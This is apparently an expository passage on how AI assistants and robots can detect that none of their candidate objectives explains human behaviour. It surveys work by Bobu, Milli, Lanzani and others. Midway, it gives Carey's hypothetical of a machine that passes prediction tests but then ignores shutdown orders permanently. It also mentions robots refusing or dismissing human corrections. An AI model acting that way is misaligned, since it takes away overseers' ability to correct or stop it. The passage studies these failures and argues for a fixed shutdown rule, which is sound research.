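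In their simplest example, a machine chooses between two actions, which we can call left and right. Each has a reward between 0 and 1, so the difference between them can be anything from −1 to 1, and only this difference affects which is better. Designers could remove the duplicates by always setting the reward for right to zero, or by splitting the difference equally between the two actions. All three sets describe the same possible preferences, but the maxmin rule treats them differently:

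| How the set represents the rewards | Worst case for left | Worst case for right | Worst case for a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right always 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Difference split equally | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With these figures, the machine is indifferent in the first case, goes right in the second and chooses at random with equal odds in the third. This is the zero-point problem again. Liu and colleagues avoid it by merging reward functions only when they agree on every policy's total reward. They proved that this leaves each policy's worst-case value unchanged, so an ideal maxmin machine would make the same choices with or without the duplicates.

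Real machines, however, have to search for the worst case, and duplicates make the search harder. The search changes the reward function in small, noisy steps, and some steps only lead from one duplicate to another. In a grid world, a substantial share of the steps were wasted this way. Removing the duplicates considerably improved the worst-case result, with the same set of preferences and the same rule.

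The method also improved scores on eight standard benchmarks, by between 9% and 108%. In a simulated walking task where the training rewards were distorted, it raised the average score from −260 to −188. As Liu and colleagues gradually put the redundant part of the reward back, the score fell to −260 again. On the eight benchmarks, they scored the method using the reward at the centre of the set, so the set always included the true reward. Removing duplicates makes a set easier to search, but it can't add an objective that the designers left out.

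## Noticing that no hypothesis fits, and what to do next

Before a machine can look for a missing objective, it needs some sign that one is missing from its list of candidates. Bayes's rule gives no such sign, so statisticians add an alternative model from outside the list for comparison.

Maria bought the more expensive tomatoes on 60 of 100 trips, where the taste hypothesis predicted 80. The rival model simply describes her as buying them at some fixed rate, which the assistant sets to 60% because that fits best. Her purchases are about 35,000 times more probable at that rate than under the taste hypothesis. The rival always fits at least as well as anything on the list, because the assistant picks the rate after seeing her purchases. But if the taste hypothesis were true, the rival would make her purchases more than seven times as probable only about one time in twenty.

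So the assistant can tell that its whole list is wrong. It still can't choose tomatoes any better, because the rival contains no objective.

### A push that no candidate explains

A household robot may have to judge from a single push whether any of its hypotheses fits. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example in which a robot arm carries a cup past a woman and she pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's objective includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from her. Her push also changes the arm's height, so a robot that learns from every push concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table.

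The method assumes that people don't waste effort. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down. After each push, the robot does the following:

1. It works out how the push $u$ would change its path, and how the new path's features $\Phi_{\text{new}}$ differ from the old ones, $\Phi_{\text{old}}$. Here the only feature is the distance to the table.
2. It finds the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the features by the same amount.
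3. It calculates a confidence score, where $k$ is the number of independent directions in which she can push:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

4. It compares this score with scores from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. This gives $w$, the probability that some candidate objective explains the push. (The full formula for $w$ also depends on the new path's features.)
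5. It updates the weights in its objective, with $\alpha$ setting the normal speed of learning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_{\text{new}} - \Phi_{\text{old}})$$

The robot minimizes the objective, so a push that lowers the arm raises the weight on staying near the table. With $w = 1$ this is the standard method, and with $w = 0$ the robot learns nothing.

For example, suppose she can push in two directions, and pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 down. A force of 1 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so the score is $2/(2 \times 9)$, or about 0.11. With a sideways force of only 0.3, the score would have been about 11.

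Bobu and colleagues first had 12 people each correct a real robot arm in ways the researchers specified. The scores were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct missing features still changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions about what people wanted.

Another 12 people then took part in a study with four tasks. In two, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone tried both the standard method and the new one without knowing how either worked. When the robot lacked the feature, its path was significantly closer to the desired one under the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the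 methods did about equally well (p = 0.999). Participants also reported having to undo less incorrect learning with the new method.

Participants did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, since the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing. The earlier pushes the robot used for comparison also included corrections to the cup's height and angle, so the study doesn't show how well the test would work on an objection for which nobody had collected examples.

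### Whole demonstrations

The same researchers extended the idea to people who guide the arm through an entire task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the robot a joint belief about the weights $\theta$ and its confidence $\kappa$. The probability that a person chooses a path $x$ is proportional to

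$$e^{-\kappa\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}$$

This is the noisily rational formula again, with $\kappa$ as the inverse of $\beta$, which measured how erratic a person is. Most methods fix $\kappa$ in advance, but here the robot tries nine values from 0.01 to 100 with each of 19 sets of weights. If every set of weights fits best with a very low $\kappa$, none of them explains what the person did.

Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

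| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | After some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
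| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 together |

The third row is a missed alarm. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a feature the robot had could substitute for the one it lacked. The fourth row is closer to a false alarm. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup to table height at once and keeping it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so they looked careless by that formula.

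Bobu and colleagues expect that as the hypothesis space grows, the robot will more often fail to notice that all its hypotheses are wrong, because a rich space usually contains one that fits any single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain them all.

### A trial period

Milli and colleagues, whose robot refused orders that none of its candidates could justify, proposed a simpler check. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their experiment). For each order, it finds the feature weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under them. If too many orders fail, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts using its own judgment. In simulations, a robot with missing features produced more value with this check than without it, and a robot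 with the right features did no worse.

The check works only for a robot that uses maximum-likelihood estimates, because such a robot can find weights to fit any order that some candidate could justify. It also detects only large gaps. With ten possible actions, a robot that sees only one irrelevant feature will be unable to justify about eight of the ten trial orders. But a robot that sees nine of the ten features that matter can justify every order, so the check will detect no problem.

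Carey objects that a machine can predict people perfectly and still do harm. In Carey's example, a human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the machine's model treats the two as the same action. It predicts her choice correctly every time and passes the trial. Afterwards, whenever it decides to take that action, it takes the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

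This applies to any test that checks only predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a person who wants the opposite and always chooses badly would pass every such test. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right objective, though failing is still good evidence that something is wrong with it.

### A missing objective or an erratic human

Failing the test doesn't reveal what is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a low $\kappa$ means that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is careless. The robot should give her input less weight if she is careless, but more attention if it lacks a feature, because her input is then the only sign of what is missing.

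*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) assumes that the person's objective is in the hypothesis space and treats answers that conflict with it as false. This protects a machine from mistaken answers and deliberate attacks, but if the assumption is wrong, the machine will reject honest answers too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) distinguishes a wrong objective from a wrong model of the human by generating simulated preferences from an objective the researchers know, which a machine with a real user can't do. A third possibility is that the person's behaviour is changing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error assumes fixed behaviour, but a person who is still learning will choose differently over time.

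Repeating a question can rule out some explanations. Suppose Rob, the booking assistant, thinks Alice wrongly refuses good hotels 30% of the time. If he proposes the same hotel on ten different days and she refuses every time, chance is a poor explanation, because random mistakes would produce ten refusals of a good hotel only about six times in a million. Something stable is causing the refusals. It might be a preference that Rob can't represent or a stable mistake, like that of the shopper who never notices the cheaper peanuts, and more repetition won't show which.

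Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with a related confusion. They give each feature $i$ a weight $\theta_i$ and a level of attention $a_i$, and assume that the probability of a demonstrated path $x$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

The robot's observations depend only on $a_i\theta_i$, the product of a person's attention to feature $i$ and how much she cares about it. If her demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary as much as they do when a simulated demonstrator ignores them. It tells her it is unsure about these features and asks her to demonstrate again with them in mind. If a feature still varies widely when she is paying attention to it, it probably doesn't matter to her.

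In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two paths and asks which they prefer. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and resets its beliefs about the neglected ones to no opinion, so the most informative questions are about those. In simulations, this improved the learned objective by 13% over the standard method after five questions and by 11% after ten. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way helped, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether it could identify them itself.

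Narrow questions also had a drawback. When one feature was unclear and simulated people considered only that feature, the robot improved at first and then got worse, because their answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly complained that they weren't sure how much to prioritise the feature.

Both methods start from a fixed list of features, and a language model judges which are relevant to the task. They can find a listed feature that the person neglected to teach, but not a feature missing from the list.

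### Fear that grows with unexplained evidence

Even without knowing what is missing, a machine can let a poor fit make it more cautious. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studied a decision maker who averages the multiplier values of several models, weighting each model by its posterior probability. The penalty $\lambda$, which measures trust in the models, now depends on how well they have done. If $R_t$ is the logarithm of the unrestricted rival's advantage after $t$ observations, then

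$$\lambda_t = \frac{c\,t}{R_t}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. (Lanzani writes the rule in terms of $1/\lambda$, which we can call the decision maker's fear.)

For Maria's assistant, $R_t$ is about 10.5 (the natural logarithm of 35,000) after 100 typical trips and about 105 after 1,000. The ratio $R_t/t$ therefore stays near 0.105, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the taste hypothesis from her behaviour, and $\lambda$ stays near $9.6c$. The assistant still becomes certain that taste is the better of its two hypotheses, but it keeps hedging in case both are wrong. If one of them were true, $R_t$ would stay small and $\lambda$ would grow without limit.

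Lanzani illustrates the benefit with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A decision maker can bet on heads, bet on tails, or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 1. The decision maker has two models, which put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%. The second is closer to the truth, so if she maximises expected utility, she ends up betting on tails forever. She expects to gain 0.2 per round but loses 0.2 on average. Under Lanzani's rule with $c$ below 0.2, she eventually stays out and stops losing money, though she never finds out that she should have bet on heads.

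If her behaviour settles on one action, her long-run decision rule depends on how her fear responds to unexplained evidence:

| Do her models explain the results of that action? | How her fear behaves | Rule she ends up following |
|---|---|---|
| One does, exactly | Fades when $R_t/t$ does | Expected utility |
| None does | Becomes negligible compared with $R_t/t$ | Expected utility, using the closest wrong models |
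| None does | Equals $R_t/(ct)$ | Multiplier rule, with $\lambda$ equal to $c$ divided by the closest model's divergence |
| None does | Outgrows $R_t/t$ | Maxmin, over every distribution that her models don't rule out |

The last row describes someone who expects even small samples to match the true odds closely. If her fear equals $R_t/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, it would be about 1.05 after 100 of Maria's trips and 10.5 after 10,000, and it would keep growing.

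Lanzani proved that setting an agent's fear to $R_t/(ct)$, with a suitable $c$, gives two guarantees when the same model fits best whatever she does. Her average payoff is never much below what she could have guaranteed herself, and it is close to the best possible if her models are nearly right. In some problems, any rule that reacts much more or much less strongly loses one of these guarantees. However, the right $c$ differs from problem to problem.

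The added caution can reduce a mistake or make it worse. Esponda and Pouzo's taxpayer works too much because she confuses her average tax rate with her marginal one. Caution leads her to work less, because that reduces her exposure to a tax bill she can't explain. But a buyer who bids too low because he doesn't realise that higher asking prices go with better goods may become even less willing to bid.

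An agent's behaviour may also never settle. In Lanzani's model of a central bank, the bank's models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank worries less that its models are wrong and tries an aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank worries more and returns to the conservative one. A machine could alternate between asking permission and acting alone for the same reason, if its models predict people's answers well but the results of its own actions badly.

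Growing fear has the same limitation as a fixed penalty, because it can't account for an objective that the candidate models rule out. Maria's assistant would still assign no risk to tasty, cheap tomatoes from abroad.

### "None of the above"

Designers who include a "none of the above" hypothesis have to choose how likely each observation would be and how valuable each action would be if it were true, as with the "something else" hypothesis described earlier.

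Bobu and colleagues' robot in effect has such a hypothesis, namely that no candidate explains the push. They model what the robot would see if this were true as random variation around its current path, and use the earlier pushes to judge how likely the hypothesis is. But they don't assign values to actions under this hypothesis. When the robot decides that a push is unexplained, it keeps its old objective, so in the opening example it would continue past the woman who had just pushed it away.

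The value doesn't have to be accurate if the goal is only to make the machine ask. Suppose again that all Rob's candidates put the hotel booking between 10 and 90, with an average of 50, so he books without asking if Alice ever errs. His designers now add "none of the above" with probability $r$ and say that the booking is then worth $-x$. The expected loss from a bad booking is $rx$ and the expected gain from a good one is $50(1-r)$, so by the earlier formula he asks as long as Alice's error rate is below

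$$\frac{rx}{rx + 50(1-r)}$$

| Probability of "none of the above" | Value of the booking in that case | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% |
| 5% | −30 | 3.1% |
| 5% | −300 | 24% |
| 50% | −30 | 37.5% |

If "none of the above" has a probability of 5%, the designers would have to value the booking below −950 in that case to make Rob give it up without asking. A much less negative value is enough to make him check with Alice if she is reasonably reliable. The last row suggests that if a poor fit on the tests described above raises the probability of "none of the above", Rob will ask more readily when his models are doing badly, and will tolerate more mistakes from Alice when he does.

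Designers still have to get the number from somewhere. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory in 2017 in which people assign a utility to consequences they can't yet imagine, and their choices reveal it. That works for people because they have some attitude to the unknown, but a machine has only what its designers put in. If they give every action the same bad value, Rob will ask about taxis and sandwiches as well as hotels. They could make the value worse for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, which seems sensible, but then they are guessing at the missing objective.

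### Adding a hypothesis later

Suppose Maria's assistant asks why she buys the more expensive tomatoes, and she mentions the local farms. The assistant now has a new hypothesis and has to fit it in with its old beliefs. Philosophers and economists call this *growing awareness*. In 2013, Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which some probability moves from the old possibilities to the new one, but the old ones keep their probabilities relative to each other. The rule doesn't determine how much probability moves.

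The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that the relative probabilities should sometimes change. In one example, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house, and suspects an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, although both possibilities were already under consideration.

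Maria's case can work the same way. After ten typical trips, the odds were 639 to 1 for taste over thrift. Suppose the assistant then learns that some thrifty people always buy the cheapest tomatoes they can, while others make an exception for local produce. If people of the second kind in her neighbourhood buy the more expensive tomatoes 60% of the time, this kind of thrift fits her record better than taste does. If the assistant splits thrift's original probability equally between the two kinds and recalculates from the same ten trips, the odds become about 1.4 to 1 in favour of thrift, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 639 to 1 for taste.

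Going through the evidence again seems the better policy for a machine. The posterior it stores in an assistance game contains no information about how well an unlisted hypothesis would have fit that evidence, so a machine that may have to add hypotheses should keep its original records.

All this works only if the person can say what is missing and the machine can represent it. If the assistant's data don't include where the tomatoes came from, it also needs a new kind of measurement. A single correction rarely shows what to measure, since someone who pushes a robot away from their body might be concerned about spilt coffee, noise or personal space.

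### Acting before the cause is clear

The machine still has to act while it looks for the cause. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask for clarification, while one doing its own task near a person might ignore corrections it can't explain and carry on. Milli and colleagues instead have their robot obey the person.

| Response to a poor fit | If an objective is missing | If the human is erratic |
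|---|---|---|
| Dismiss her input | Ignores a real objection | Avoids learning from mistakes |
| Obey her | Does what she wants | Carries out her mistakes |
| Stop and ask | Loses time, may learn what is missing | Loses time, may get a wrong answer |

Dismissing her input looks like the worst default for any machine that could do serious harm, because it removes her influence when the machine's model of her preferences is least accurate. Stopping is the only response tolerable in both columns, provided that stopping is safe. It usually is for a robot arm carrying a cup, but it may not be for the controller of a chemical plant's cooling system unless engineers have installed a backup.

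A machine that stops only after failing a test will carry on whenever the test misses a problem. This is a good reason to keep a fixed rule that it must stop when told to, whether or not its models fit, and to put that rule in something like the small, separately verified module that Carey recommends. The module has to recognise the shutdown command without relying on the learned model, because a machine that confuses shutting down with some other action could misread the command.
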